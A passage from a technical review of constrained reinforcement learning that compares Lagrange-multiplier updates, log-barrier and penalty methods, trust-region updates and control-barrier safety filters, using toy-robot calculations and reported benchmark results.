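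*Saute RL* (2022), however, reports no significant difference between PID and ordinary multipliers, even after considerable tuning. Ji and colleagues warn that too large a proportional gain makes the multiplier oscillate, while too large a derivative gain makes it react to noise. If rewards are multiplied by ten, the gains must be too, unless the algorithm rescales the gradients, as Stooke and colleagues recommend.

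The running total grows too quickly when the limit is tight and the first policies are very unsafe. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces it with a weighted average that gradually discounts old violations. But once the policy and λ settle, this average equals the current excess, so λ can stay above zero only if the policy stays above the limit. If K_P and K_I sum to 10, the toy robot comes to rest at x = 3.33.

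### A limit that tightens gradually

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, borrow active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) from engineering. It has two parts. The first is a reference cost r, which starts at the policy's current cost and slides smoothly down to d, so that the multiplier doesn't build up a huge total early in training. The second is an observer, a running estimate of everything other than the multiplier that is changing the cost. Combining them gives

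λ = (k_p + ωk_d)(J_C − r) + (k_d + ω)(J_C′ − r′) + ωk_p ∫(J_C − r) dt − r″

where k_p and k_d are gains and ω controls how fast the observer adapts. The algorithm sets ω during training from the observed costs. In this form the observer is no longer visible as a separate part, and what remains is a PID controller with linked gains that aims at r instead of d.

The experiments used three robots on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five random seeds. The main measure was the violation rate, the share of training episodes whose cost exceeded the limit. The table gives the means for PPO.

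| Task | Ordinary multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Button | 89.8% | 85.1% | 50.2% |
| Car, Circle | 46.7% | 52.8% | 21.4% |
| Racecar, Goal | 80.9% | 72.3% | 47.1% |
| Racecar, Push | 57.9% | 70.8% | 47.3% |

Zhang and colleagues report reductions of up to 74 per cent in violations, 89 per cent in violation size and 67 per cent in average cost. These figures match those from a comparison with PID on Racecar Goal, using the best of three values of k_p. The violation rate on that task was 20 per cent at k_p = 0.01, 33 per cent at 0.1 and 70 per cent at 1, so the method still needs tuning. The PID baseline ran at one fixed setting on every task. Removing the moving reference, r, raised the violation rate from 33 to 65 per cent, which suggests that r provides much of the benefit.

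Part of the improvement also comes from staying further below the limit. On the Hopper velocity task with TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, ADRC cut the violation rate from 39 per cent under PID to 1 per cent, but average cost fell from 24.4 to 12.0 and reward fell by a quarter. ADRC's results were also weaker with DDPG and TD3, which learn from stored experience. On Racecar Button, the ordinary multiplier had fewer violations than ADRC with both algorithms. Some of the DDPG and TD3 figures are unreliable, since the same numbers appear under Car Push in one table and Car Goal in another, with the PID and ordinary rows swapped.

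### Solving for the multiplier after every batch

Yu and colleagues go back to the bang-bang response and smooth it. Their method, Structural Dual Adaptation (SDLA), has no multiplier learning rate. After each batch of episodes, it finds the λ between 0 and λ_max that minimises

τ log E[exp((R − λC)/τ)] + λ(d − c) + λ²/(2b)

where R and C are an episode's reward and cost, c is the mean cost, and τ and b are settings. The squared term turns the jump into a slope. Unless λ is at one of its two ends, the solution satisfies

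λ = b (c + m − d)

where m is another average of the episodes' costs, with more weight on episodes that have a high reward after the penalty. If all episodes cost the same, m equals c, and the penalty starts when cost passes d/2. With a limit of 25, it starts at 12.5.

Since λ now depends only on the current batch, the cost need not settle exactly at d. The toy robot comes to rest at its limit of 3 if b = 4/3, but at 4.68 if b = 0.1. Yu and colleagues prove that their method reaches the exact optimum only if b is matched to the optimal multiplier, which nobody knows in advance. Their convergence theorem also requires the combined response of policy and multiplier to be weak enough. If the toy robot and its multiplier take turns responding exactly to each other, they converge only when b is below 1, so they don't converge at b = 4/3, the value that would bring the robot to rest at its limit.

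Yu and colleagues compared SDLA with PPO-Lagrangian throughout training on two velocity tasks with a cost limit of 25. On Ant, cost was above the limit in 6.7 per cent of updates with SDLA, compared with 38.7 per cent with PPO-Lagrangian. On Walker2d, the shares were 13.0 and 41.7 per cent. Cost also crossed the limit less often with SDLA. SDLA's multiplier moved about ten times as much per update as PPO-Lagrangian's, so a steadier cost doesn't require a steadier multiplier.

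Starting the penalty early, at d/2, reduced violations much more on Ant than on Swimmer. On Ant, a variant with the squared term but no early start was above the limit in 52.9 per cent of updates. Adding the early start lowered this to 24.8 per cent, and the full method lowered it to 6.7 per cent. On Swimmer, the corresponding figures were 77.9, 74.1 and 27.1 per cent.

The comparison with PID comes from HASARD, a benchmark in which the agent sees through a first-person camera. SDLA's mean cost met the limit in all 18 settings, while PID's exceeded it in nine, though never by more than 5 per cent. The PID results came from archived runs.

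### Guidance that doesn't relax

An ordinary multiplier falls when cost drops below the limit, which lets reward pull the policy back out. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, add a second multiplier, μ, that never falls. Their safety-guiding policy constraint works with algorithms that learn from stored experience, and it changes only how the policy trains:

1. For a stored state, take the action that the policy would choose, and use a learned cost estimate to predict the cost that follows.
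2. If the prediction exceeds d, try a few random changes to the action (15 in velocity tasks and 63 in navigation tasks), and pick the one that best trades a lower predicted excess against a small change.
3. Train the policy towards the changed action, with strength μ.
4. Raise μ in proportion to the size of the change. If no change was needed, or none helped, leave μ as it is.

Liu and colleagues use the term "predicted safe set" for the actions whose predicted cost is at most d. Unlike the safe set in control theory, this set depends on a learned estimate.

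The tests covered eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, with the method added to TD3 and to soft actor-critic (SAC). After training, both versions had a mean cost within the limit on every task. With ordinary multipliers, SAC exceeded the limit on four tasks and TD3 on three. With PID, SAC exceeded it on three and TD3 on two. On Ant, the method lowered SAC's mean cost from 22.1 to 7.0 and the standard deviation of cost from 32.9 to 8.7, while reward more than doubled. TD3's cost there fell from 20.0 to 5.0, but its reward also fell, from 2,540 to 2,201.

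Most of these costs are far below 25. This may be partly because the multiplier μ never decreases, so an overestimate of cost can raise it permanently. Results also varied erratically with the number of candidate actions, counting the unchanged one. For SAC on Hopper, the final cost was 4.0 with 16 candidates, 41.9 with 64, 18.9 with 256 and 1.0 with 1,024.

### Different limits, different winners

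Liu and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with limits of 5 and 15. Their Hopper results show that a comparison at one limit is a poor guide to a comparison at another. The table gives mean costs after training.

| Cost limit | TD3, ordinary | TD3, PID | SAC, ordinary | SAC, PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 390.2 | 79.4 | 32.7 | 58.1 |
| 15 | 7.3 | 28.1 | 22.6 | 32.6 |
| 25 | 72.9 | 32.4 | 17.1 | 34.1 |

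With TD3, PID had the lower cost at limits of 5 and 25 and the higher cost at 15. With SAC, it had the higher cost at all three limits. Many of the standard deviations are larger than the means, and each setting had only five training runs, so chance probably explains some of the reversals. Spoor and colleagues used many more runs and also found that the ranking of update rules changed with the limit.

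SGPC kept mean cost within the limit on all four tasks at both tighter limits, but it didn't always get the highest reward. On the Point robot's Goal task with a limit of 15, TD3 with PID got a reward of 24.4 at a cost of 11.5, while the two SGPC versions got rewards of 22.7 and 19.4 at costs of 6.3 and 4.1.

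## Gradient blow-up and ill-conditioning near the limit

A learned multiplier responds to the cost it observes, so the policy often breaks the limit before the penalty has grown large enough. A log barrier makes the penalty grow as slack shrinks, so it pushes a policy back before its cost reaches the limit. The drawback is that the slope and curvature of the objective grow without bound near the limit, which is usually where the best policy lies. (Control barrier functions, which the next section covers, have a similar name but constrain a running system's actions and not its training.)

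### The barrier's gradient and curvature

Write s for the slack, d − J_C(π), and w for the weight of the barrier. The algorithm maximises

B(π) = J_R(π) + w log s

The logarithm falls without bound as s approaches zero, and it has no value at zero or below. With g_R and g_C as the gradients of expected reward and expected cost, the chain rule gives

∇B = g_R − (w/s) g_C

This is an ordinary Lagrangian step with w/s as the multiplier, so there is no separate multiplier to learn. The barrier also adds curvature of (w/s²)|g_C|² along the cost gradient, plus w/s times the curvature of the cost. For a fixed weight, halving the slack doubles the barrier's gradient and quadruples the main curvature term, the one with w/s².

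For the one-number robot, the objective becomes 10x − x² + w log(3 − x). With slack s = 3 − x, the slope is zero where 4 + 2s = w/s, so the optimum is at s = √(1 + w/2) − 1. The curvature there is 2 + w/s².

| Weight w | Slack at the optimum | Reward given up | Curvature | Largest stable step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 22 | 0.092 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.099 | 166 | 0.012 |
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.010 | 1,606 | 0.0012 |

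The largest stable step size is 2 divided by the curvature. With a larger step, gradient ascent near the optimum moves further from it at each update. Reducing the lost reward by a factor of ten raises the curvature roughly tenfold, so the largest stable step becomes roughly ten times smaller.

The barrier's slope at the optimum, w/s, is only 4.4, 4.05 and 4.005 in the three cases, because it balances a reward slope of about 4. It becomes very large only if the robot gets much closer to the limit than the optimum. At w = 0.01 and a slack of 0.0001, the barrier's slope is 100, and a step size of 0.01 moves the robot from x = 2.9999 back to 2.04. From x = 2.99, the same step size moves it to 3.02, where the logarithm is undefined.

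### Large gradients and ill-conditioning

A large gradient is not a problem in itself. Multiplying an objective by 1,000 makes its gradient 1,000 times larger, and dividing the step size by 1,000 restores the original path. Even the toy problem at w = 0.01 is easy to solve with a small enough step size.

Ill-conditioning needs at least two directions. Suppose the robot also chooses a number y, which has no effect on cost, and loses (y − 1)² of reward. The curvature in y is 2 for every barrier weight. At w = 0.01, a step size of 1/1,606 suits x but removes only 1/803 of the error in y per update. Halving that error takes 556 updates, compared with 57 at w = 0.1 and 7 at w = 1. Lowering w from 1 to 0.01 therefore makes y nearly 80 times slower to learn, even though y doesn't affect safety.

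### When the slack is an estimate

The toy robot example uses the exact slack, but a reinforcement learner has to estimate it by running episodes and averaging their costs. At w = 0.1, the barrier's slope at the optimum is 4.05. Underestimating the slack by 0.01 raises the slope to 6.8, and overestimating it by 0.01 lowers the slope to 2.9. The average of these two slopes is 4.8, which is higher than 4.05, so noise tends to push the policy further from the limit than the chosen weight implies.

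At w = 0.01, an error of 0.01 is four times the slack. If the estimated slack s is too low by that much, it is −0.0075 and its logarithm is undefined. A program that only computes w/s still gets a multiplier, −1.3, which pushes the robot towards the limit.

Errors of this relative size are plausible on standard benchmarks. If single-episode costs have a standard deviation of 20, the average over 20 episodes has a standard error of about 4.5. A policy with a true mean cost of 24 against a limit of 25 will then appear to exceed the limit in about two out of five batches.

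Averaging over more episodes makes the barrier's slope more accurate, but the number required rises steeply as the slack shrinks. An error e in the estimated slack s changes the slope by about we/s², where w is the barrier weight. Averaging n episodes shrinks e in proportion to 1/√n, so keeping the change below ε takes a number of episodes proportional to w²/(ε²s⁴). *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2025) proves a bound of this form. With w and ε fixed, halving the slack multiplies the bound by 16.

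### Interior-point policy optimisation

Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, applied the barrier to neural-network policies by adding log(s)/t to PPO's objective, so w = 1/t. They prove that with m constraints the method loses at most m/t in objective value. The toy robot's losses of 0.95, 0.099 and 0.010 are just under this bound. However, the proof assumes that a point with zero gradient maximises the Lagrangian, which is true for a concave problem like the robot's but not generally for a neural network.

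On three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs each, IPO earned more reward than CPO and had a lower constraint cost, though CPO converged faster. Raising t increased both reward and constraint cost and slowed convergence, as the toy problem suggests.

IPO's step size doesn't depend on the slack, so nothing prevents an individual update from crossing the limit, beyond which the original objective is undefined.

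### Staying inside the limit throughout training

Safe exploration, as Ni and Kamgarpour define it, means that every policy produced during training meets the limit. They analysed LB-SGD, a log-barrier method that Usmanova and colleagues had developed for general optimisation problems. It recalculates the step size for every update:

1. Estimate the slack from sampled episodes, and use the lower end of its confidence interval.
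2. Estimate how steeply cost changes along the proposed update, and use the upper end of that interval.
3. Combine the two into an estimate of the objective's curvature, and cap the step size at its inverse.
4. Apply a second cap, so that no constraint loses more than half its slack in one update.

If training starts from a policy with known slack, then with high probability the slack never falls below a fixed multiple of the weight w. The bound on the number of samples needed to come within about ε of the best permitted reward grows as 1/ε⁶, because w has to shrink in proportion to ε and the slack shrinks with it. Each gradient estimate then takes about 1/ε⁴ episodes, and training takes about 1/ε² updates. A method that only keeps the average violation at zero has a bound of 1/ε⁴.

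The guarantee also requires that, near the limit, some direction always increases every small slack at a minimum rate or faster. Ni and Kamgarpour give an example without this property, in which the slack can shrink to the order of e^(−1/w), or about 0.00005 at w = 0.1. The bound is far too loose to estimate training time, because for a single constraint it contains the factor (1 − γ)⁻²², which is 10⁴⁴ at γ = 0.99.

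In the gridworld experiment, IPO also stayed within its limits, but only with a hand-tuned step size. LB-SGD needed no such tuning, although it used more samples per update near the boundary.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the same step-size rule to training on people's judgments. Their method estimates gradients without numerical rewards or costs, by making small random changes to the policy and having evaluators compare the results, so the altered policies have to be safe too. They point out that an error in a cost gradient is multiplied by w/s, while an error in the slack is multiplied by w/s². As w shrinks, the gradient error has to shrink in proportion to w, but the slack error has to shrink in proportion to w².

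In a test on a language model with 3 billion parameters, over three runs of 300 updates, a method that learns a multiplier broke the harmlessness limit at 43.5 per cent of updates, while the barrier method never broke it. The barrier method raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, while the multiplier method reached 2.94. The multiplier method still averaged 2.86 over the updates at which it met the limit, so its advantage didn't come only from unsafe policies.

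The experiment trained only eight parameters, and other models simulated the evaluators. Each update used 1,024 responses with 256 harmlessness judgments each, which adds up to about 79 million judgments per run. No team of human evaluators could supply that many, so the result mainly shows that the method works when feedback is abundant.

### A penalty that rises gradually

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the logarithm with a curve that has a value on both sides of the limit. Their method, IP3O, subtracts a penalty from PPO's objective. Above the limit, the penalty is η times the excess cost. Below it, with slack s, the penalty is

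ηα (exp(−s/α) − 1)

which is negative and so acts as a small bonus for staying safe. The slope of the penalty works as a multiplier equal to η exp(−s/α). It rises smoothly to η at the limit and stays there, so the gradient cannot blow up. (They describe IPO as penalising a policy only after a violation, but its multiplier 1/(ts) acts at every level of slack.)

Hazra and colleagues used η = 20 throughout. With that value, setting α = 0.5 on the toy problem gives an optimum with a slack of 0.66 and a curvature of about 13. Lowering α to 0.1 reduces the slack to 0.15 and raises the curvature to 45. The method therefore has the same trade-off as the barrier, since moving the optimum closer to the limit increases the objective's curvature there.

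The toy results also contradict the paper's theorem that the penalised and constrained problems have exactly the same solutions whenever η is at least as large as the optimal multiplier. Here the optimal multiplier is 4 and η is 20, but the robot still stops short of 3. The proof fails just inside the limit, where the bonus for extra slack grows at a rate higher than the optimal multiplier. A second theorem in the paper does allow for an error that depends on α.

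The experiments covered velocity tasks with α = 0.5, Safety-Gymnasium's Goal and Button tasks with α = 0.1, and a third set of simulated tasks with α = 1. Each run lasted 2.5 million steps with a cost limit of 25. Hazra and colleagues' curves and charts show that IP3O had the lowest violations overall on the velocity tasks and the third set. It came slightly behind the best method on Goal and Button, where it often exceeded the limit.

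They also varied α on two velocity tasks. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 increased reward but led to frequent violations, and raising it above 0.5 made little difference to safety. These values of α are small compared with a limit of 25. At α = 0.5, the multiplier rises gradually from 0.4 at a slack of 2 to 20 at the limit, and this range of slack is probably narrower than the sampling error in the cost.

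### Correcting for the steepness of the cost

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, keep the ordinary learned multiplier and add a correction that switches on only above the limit. If e is the excess cost, the smallest change to the network's weights that removes it, to first order, is

−e g_C / |g_C|²

Constraint-sensitive policy optimization (CSPO) adds the penalty αe²/(2|g_C|²), whose negative gradient is a fraction α of this change. For the toy robot at x = 5, the excess is 2 and the full correction is a move of −2. If the cost were 10x with a limit of 30, the excess would be 20 and the cost slope 10, but the correction would still be −2. The gradient of an ordinary squared penalty, e²/2, would increase from 2 to 200.

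Dividing by |g_C|² keeps the penalty's curvature along the cost gradient at about α, however steep the cost is. The correction vanishes inside the limit, so it doesn't move the optimum. But CSPO acts only after a violation, so it doesn't ensure safety during training. It also needs a good estimate of the cost gradient, and because raw estimates are noisy, Belouadah and colleagues clip and smooth the scaling factor.

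The experiments compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. Each method had five runs of 10 million steps per task. α was 0.85 for velocity tasks and 0.3 for navigation tasks. The table gives reward, with cost in brackets, averaged over the middle half of the results from the last 100 rounds of training.

| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
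| Ant | 3,232 (24.5) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,124 (26.6) |
| Humanoid | 6,497 (18.0) | 6,415 (25.5) | 6,270 (30.4) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,008 (15.5) | 1,841 (24.6) | 1,826 (23.8) |
| Hopper | 1,692 (7.1) | 607 (22.6) | 186 (27.1) |
| Swimmer | 91 (4.8) | 64 (30.5) | 45 (25.6) |
| Car, Button | 0.70 (23.4) | 0.52 (25.8) | 1.13 (34.7) |
| Car, Goal | 27.1 (24.0) | 27.7 (26.8) | 27.4 (27.1) |
| Point, Button | 10.2 (24.4) | 9.1 (24.1) | 7.9 (28.6) |
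| Point, Goal | 23.8 (23.7) | 21.8 (22.0) | 23.4 (27.5) |

CSPO met the limit on all nine tasks, but on HalfCheetah the PID multiplier earned more reward (2,798) while also meeting the limit, with a cost of 24.2. IPO exceeded the limit on eight tasks. A true log barrier is undefined above the limit, so the software must have substituted something else once the estimated cost passed 25.

CSPO also recovered from violations sooner than PPO-Lagrangian on every task. Recovery took an average of 5.2 rounds of training on Ant, compared with 14.0 for PPO-Lagrangian, and 2.3 on Hopper, compared with 20.7. CSPO didn't always have fewer violations, though, as both methods had about 122 on Ant.

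It is less clear how much the scaling by steepness contributes. APPO, an augmented Lagrangian method, uses a squared penalty without that scaling. It recovered faster than CSPO on Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah, and CSPO's lead on most of the other tasks was small. Most of CSPO's improvement over PPO-Lagrangian may therefore come from the squared penalty rather than the scaling.

### When almost no policy is permitted

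Ill-conditioning can also arise without a barrier, if even the safest policy barely meets the limit. Let ζ be the largest slack that any policy can attain, and π_s a policy that attains it. Slater's condition, which many convergence proofs assume, says that ζ is above zero. It gives a bound on the optimal multiplier λ:

1. At the optimal multiplier, the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies equals the best permitted reward, R*(d). This is the zero duality gap that Paternain and colleagues proved.
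2. The value for π_s is J_R(π_s) + λζ, which therefore cannot exceed R*(d).
3. Rearranging gives λ ≤ (R*(d) − J_R(π_s)) / ζ.

For the errand robot, π_s is the slow run, which has a slack of 25. The bound is (7 − 4)/25 = 0.12, which equals the correct multiplier.

A small ζ allows the multiplier to be very large. Suppose the one-number robot has to stay close to x = 1, with a cost of (x − 1)² and a limit equal to ζ. Its best permitted choice is x = 1 + √ζ, where dividing the reward slope by the cost slope gives a multiplier of 4/√ζ − 1. This is 3 when ζ = 1, 39 when ζ = 0.01 and 399 when ζ = 0.0001. The curvature of the Lagrangian is 2 + 2λ, which rises from 8 to 80 to 800, while a direction unrelated to cost still has a curvature of 2.

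With a cost limit of zero and no negative costs, Slater's condition fails and a log barrier has no value for any policy.

A small ζ also makes learning take longer. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, study problems with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. If the final policy may exceed the limit by ε, their algorithm needs about SAH³/ε² episodes, the same as without a limit. If it may not exceed the limit at all, the number is about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²). (Both figures leave out constants and logarithmic terms.)

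A rough argument explains the extra factor of H²/ζ². To be sure of meeting the limit, the learner must aim for one that is stricter by at least the error in its cost estimates. Each unit of tightening reduces reward by up to λ, which can be as large as H/ζ because an episode's reward is at most H. To lose no more than ε in reward, the learner must therefore estimate cost to within εζ/H. Substituting εζ/H for ε in SAH³/ε² gives SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²).

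For 100-step episodes, the factor is 400 when the attainable slack is 5 and 10,000 when it is 1. A lower bound for a closely related setting has the same dependence on ζ, even for learners that can sample any state and action. This suggests that a better algorithm couldn't avoid this dependence.

### Trust-region updates at the limit

CPO uses neither a barrier nor a gradually learned multiplier, but it has its own difficulties near the limit. As Belouadah and colleagues set out, each update chooses the change Δ to the network's weights that maximises g_R · Δ subject to two conditions:

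J_C + g_C · Δ ≤ d and ½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

The Fisher information matrix H measures how strongly a change in the weights alters the policy's action probabilities. The condition involving H is called the trust region.

At zero slack, the cost condition becomes g_C · Δ ≤ 0. If the reward and cost gradients are less than 90 degrees apart, a step along the reward gradient also raises cost. Fan and colleagues call this gradient conflict. CPO removes the part of the step that would raise cost.

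Near the best permitted policy, removing the reward gradient's component along the cost gradient leaves little, because at the optimum the reward gradient is λ times the cost gradient. For example, if the reward gradient is (4, 0.1) and the cost gradient is (1, 0), the remaining step under Euclidean distance is (0, 0.1). If sampling noise rotates the estimated cost gradient by about 3 degrees, to (1, 0.05), the remaining step becomes about (0.005, −0.1), so the useful part has reversed direction.

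Several methods, including PCRPO and GradS, base their updates on the angle between the two gradients. Fan and colleagues object that policies with the same angle can have very different amounts of slack.

If the current policy is over the limit, a single update may not be able to satisfy both the limit and the trust region. The toy robot at x = 3.5 can change x by at most 0.1 per update, so it cannot get back to the limit of 3 in one. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and lowers the estimated cost as far as the trust region allows. The robot needs five of these steps to return to its limit.

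Two later methods change this scheme:

- PCPO takes the reward step first and then moves to the nearest policy whose estimated cost is within the limit.
- C-TRPO adds a barrier-like term to the measure of distance, so that the trust region excludes unsafe policies, but it still needs recovery steps when estimation errors take it over the limit.

In the CSPO experiments, CPO's costs on the four navigation tasks were 33.3, 27.4, 25.0 and 26.9, against a limit of 25. C-TRPO exceeded the limit on three of the four. Solving each update as a constrained problem therefore doesn't ensure that costs stay within the limit when the gradients and costs are estimates.

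### Why Newton steps don't solve it

Engineers have used log barriers to solve large optimisation problems for decades, and ill-conditioning rarely prevents a solution. Classical interior-point solvers use Newton steps, which multiply the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of curvatures. In the two-direction toy problem, a Newton step divides the slope in x by about 1,606 and the slope in y by 2. One full step removes the error in y, whatever the weight of the barrier.

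These solvers also start with a large weight and reduce it in stages, beginning each stage from the previous solution. That solution may still be far from the new optimum. If the toy robot has settled at w = 0.1 and the weight drops to 0.01, the next Newton step is 0.2 long, eight times the remaining slack. The solver shortens the step until it stays inside the limit and improves the objective, which takes little computation when the solver can calculate the slack exactly.

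Sampled policy gradients rarely allow any of this:

- **Size.** A small network with 8,000 weights has a Hessian with about 32 million distinct entries, and training would have to estimate them from noisy episodes.
- **Noise.** The barrier's curvature depends on 1/s², so it is even more sensitive to errors than the gradient. At w = 0.1, an error of 0.01 in the slack changes the estimated curvature from 166 to anything between 85 and 465.
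- **Trial steps.** Checking the slack of a candidate policy directly means running it for many episodes, and some of the candidates may be unsafe.
- **Shape.** A neural network's objective is not concave, so an unmodified Newton step can head towards a minimum or a saddle point.

Common substitutes for the Hessian don't reliably correct the ill-conditioning. CPO's matrix H rescales directions by their effect on action probabilities but doesn't account for slack. Adam, the optimiser that many PPO implementations use, rescales each weight separately, which helps only if the steep direction lines up with individual weights. The step-size rule of Ni and Kamgarpour needs no Hessian, but it shortens the step equally in every direction, which keeps training safe but leaves progress along directions like y as slow as before.

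The barrier's curvature is greatest along a known direction, the cost gradient, so an algorithm might partly correct the ill-conditioning by rescaling only that direction, much as CSPO does for its penalty above the limit. It would still have to divide by an estimated slack, so noise in the estimate would remain a problem.

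## Chattering in safety filters

Unlike a log barrier, which changes how a policy trains, a safety filter changes the policy's actions while the system is running. It projects each proposed action onto the set of safe actions, which leaves actions that are already safe unchanged.

A safety filter requires a model of the system but not of the policy, so engineers can put one around a neural network that nobody knows how to verify. If the policy earns more reward near the edge of the safe set, it keeps choosing actions that move the system outwards, and the filter keeps correcting them. The resulting chattering wears out motors, and in some experiments it has carried the system out of the safe set.

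### The filter as a quadratic program

A control barrier function h(x) is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. Suppose that the state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action, f is the drift without any action, and g is the effect of the action. Then h changes at the rate

ḣ = L_f h + L_g h · u

where L_f h comes from the drift and L_g h measures how strongly the action affects h. The filter that Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024) study in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations* solves

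minimise ½ |u − π(x)|² subject to ḣ ≥ −γ(h)

where π(x) is the policy's proposal and γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. Deep inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. The permitted rate shrinks towards the edge, where h may not fall at all. The objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear in u, which makes this a quadratic program, a kind of problem that a small computer can solve many times a second.

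With one constraint and no limits on the size of the action, the solution is to add e L_g h / |L_g h|² to any proposal that makes ḣ too low by an amount e. CSPO's correction to a network's weights had the same form. The filter's correction has size e / |L_g h|, so it can be very large when L_g h is small.

Suppose a robot is at distance s from a limit and moves straight towards it at speed u. With h = s and γ(h) = a·h, the constraint becomes u ≤ a·s. If a = 5 per second, a robot commanded to travel at 2 metres per second starts to slow down 0.4 metres from the limit. From then on its distance shrinks in proportion to e^(−5t), so it gets ever closer without arriving, and its speed changes smoothly. There is no chattering in this ideal case. Chattering comes from several kinds of departure from the ideal case, and each needs its own remedy.

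### Sliding modes, boundary layers and Zeno behaviour

Control engineers dealt with rapid switching long before safety filters existed, and sliding-mode control uses it on purpose. The engineer picks a surface in the state space, and the controller applies full force towards it, reversing the force whenever the state crosses the surface. In the ideal model, the reversals are infinitely fast and average out to smooth motion along the surface, called a sliding mode. Real motors and computers have delays, so the state overshoots each time and the force reverses at a finite rate, which is what "chattering" originally meant.

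The standard fix is a boundary layer, which replaces the abrupt reversal with a ramp. Full force applies only beyond some distance φ from the surface, and within φ the force is proportional to the distance. This reduces precision, because a steady disturbance half as strong as the full force holds the state at φ/2 from the surface instead of on it. The barrier condition u ≤ a·s is a ramp of the same kind. For a robot commanded to travel at speed v, the layer is v/a wide, so as a grows, the layer narrows and the filter approaches an abrupt stop at the limit.

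Zeno behaviour means infinitely many switches in a finite time. In the textbook example, a ball bounces for 1 second, then for half a second, then for a quarter, and so on, completing infinitely many bounces within 2 seconds. Only a mathematical model can show Zeno behaviour. A controller that updates every T seconds switches at most once per update, so it may chatter indefinitely without being Zeno. A sliding mode differs from both chattering and Zeno behaviour, since the idealised motion along the surface is smooth and has no separate switching times.

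### Switching to a backup

The simplest safety mechanism, the Simplex architecture, switches abruptly between the learned policy and a trusted backup controller. It runs the policy while the backup could still recover the system, and switches to the backup when continuing would put that recovery at risk. Suppose the policy moves a robot forward at 1 metre per second, the backup moves it back at the same speed, and the switch acts every 0.1 seconds based only on the current position. The robot then moves back and forth over the same 10 centimetres, reversing ten times a second.

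Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, describe similar toggling in barrier filters, where small fluctuations near the edge turn the constraint on and off. They prefer Simplex partly for this reason, but a bare switch has the same weakness unless something delays the return to the policy. A minimum dwell time can do this by keeping the backup active for a set period after each switch, though it reduces usable space and time. With a dwell time of 1 second, the robot in the example retreats a metre after each approach.

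Blending is the equivalent of a boundary layer. It applies

u = (1 − σ) · policy + σ · backup

where σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the state nears the boundary. Jäger and colleagues point out that the two controllers may cancel each other and leave the system stuck somewhere that neither would have chosen. Proving that the blend is safe is also difficult, and may require σ to rise well before the backup is necessary.

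Computation is less of a problem for their own Simplex design because it does most of the analysis in advance. Its decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period.

### Sampling too slowly

The barrier condition guarantees safety only if the filter updates continuously. A real filter checks the condition every T seconds and holds the action constant in between. In one step, the robot on a line moves asT towards its limit, so its new distance is

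s − asT = (1 − aT) s

Each step therefore multiplies the distance by 1 − aT. At a = 15 and T = 0.1 seconds, the factor is −0.5, so the robot crosses its limit. The table shows distances for a robot that starts 6 centimetres from its limit, with T = 0.1 seconds and a policy that always proposes 2 metres per second. Negative distances are violations.

| a (per second) | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
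|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 cm | 1.5 cm | 0.75 cm |
| 10 | 0 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| 15 | −3 cm | 1.5 cm | −0.75 cm |
| 20 | −6 cm | 6 cm | −6 cm |
| 25 | −9 cm | 13.5 cm | −6.5 cm |

At a = 15, the robot crosses the limit on every step, although each swing is half the size of the one before. At a = 20, the swings do not shrink. At a = 25, they grow until the policy's speed caps them, and the robot keeps crossing the limit by up to 12 centimetres.

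The robot stays on the safe side of the boundary as long as aT is at most 1. An engineer can achieve this by reducing T, which requires more computation, or by reducing a, which makes the robot slow down from further away and leaves less usable space. With ten updates a second, a can be at most 10 and the filter has to intervene from 20 centimetres away. With 100 updates a second, the filter can wait until the robot is 2 centimetres away.

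Another remedy is a discrete-time barrier function, which directly constrains the state at the next update. For most systems, the filter then has to solve a nonlinear problem instead of a quadratic program at every step, and Brunke and colleagues note that this is harder to do in real time.

For more general systems, Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2024), in *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions*, derive an upper limit on T. Between two updates, the state can move by at most

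(V/L)(e^(LT) − 1)

where V is the fastest that the state can change and L measures how much that speed varies from one state to another. The filter has to keep a margin inside the edge large enough to cover this movement, and the required margin grows if the filtered action itself changes steeply with the state. In their simulated example, a small margin sufficed at 10,000 updates a second. At 100 updates, the margin was so large that the quadratic program had no solution.

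### Looking one step ahead

A predictive safety filter replaces the barrier function with a search for a plan. At each step, it uses a model to look for a sequence of actions that respects every limit despite bounded model error and ends in a set of states where a known controller can keep the system safe. It then applies the plan's first action. The ordinary version chooses the plan whose first action is closest to the one the policy proposed.

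*Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) traces chattering to the filter's practice of minimizing only the first correction. The filter therefore accepts a proposed action that takes the system almost to the last point from which a safe plan exists, even if a large correction must follow. That correction may push the system back, but a policy trained without the filter has had no reason to learn to stay away, so it approaches again.

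Their remedy is to count the next M corrections. The filter minimises

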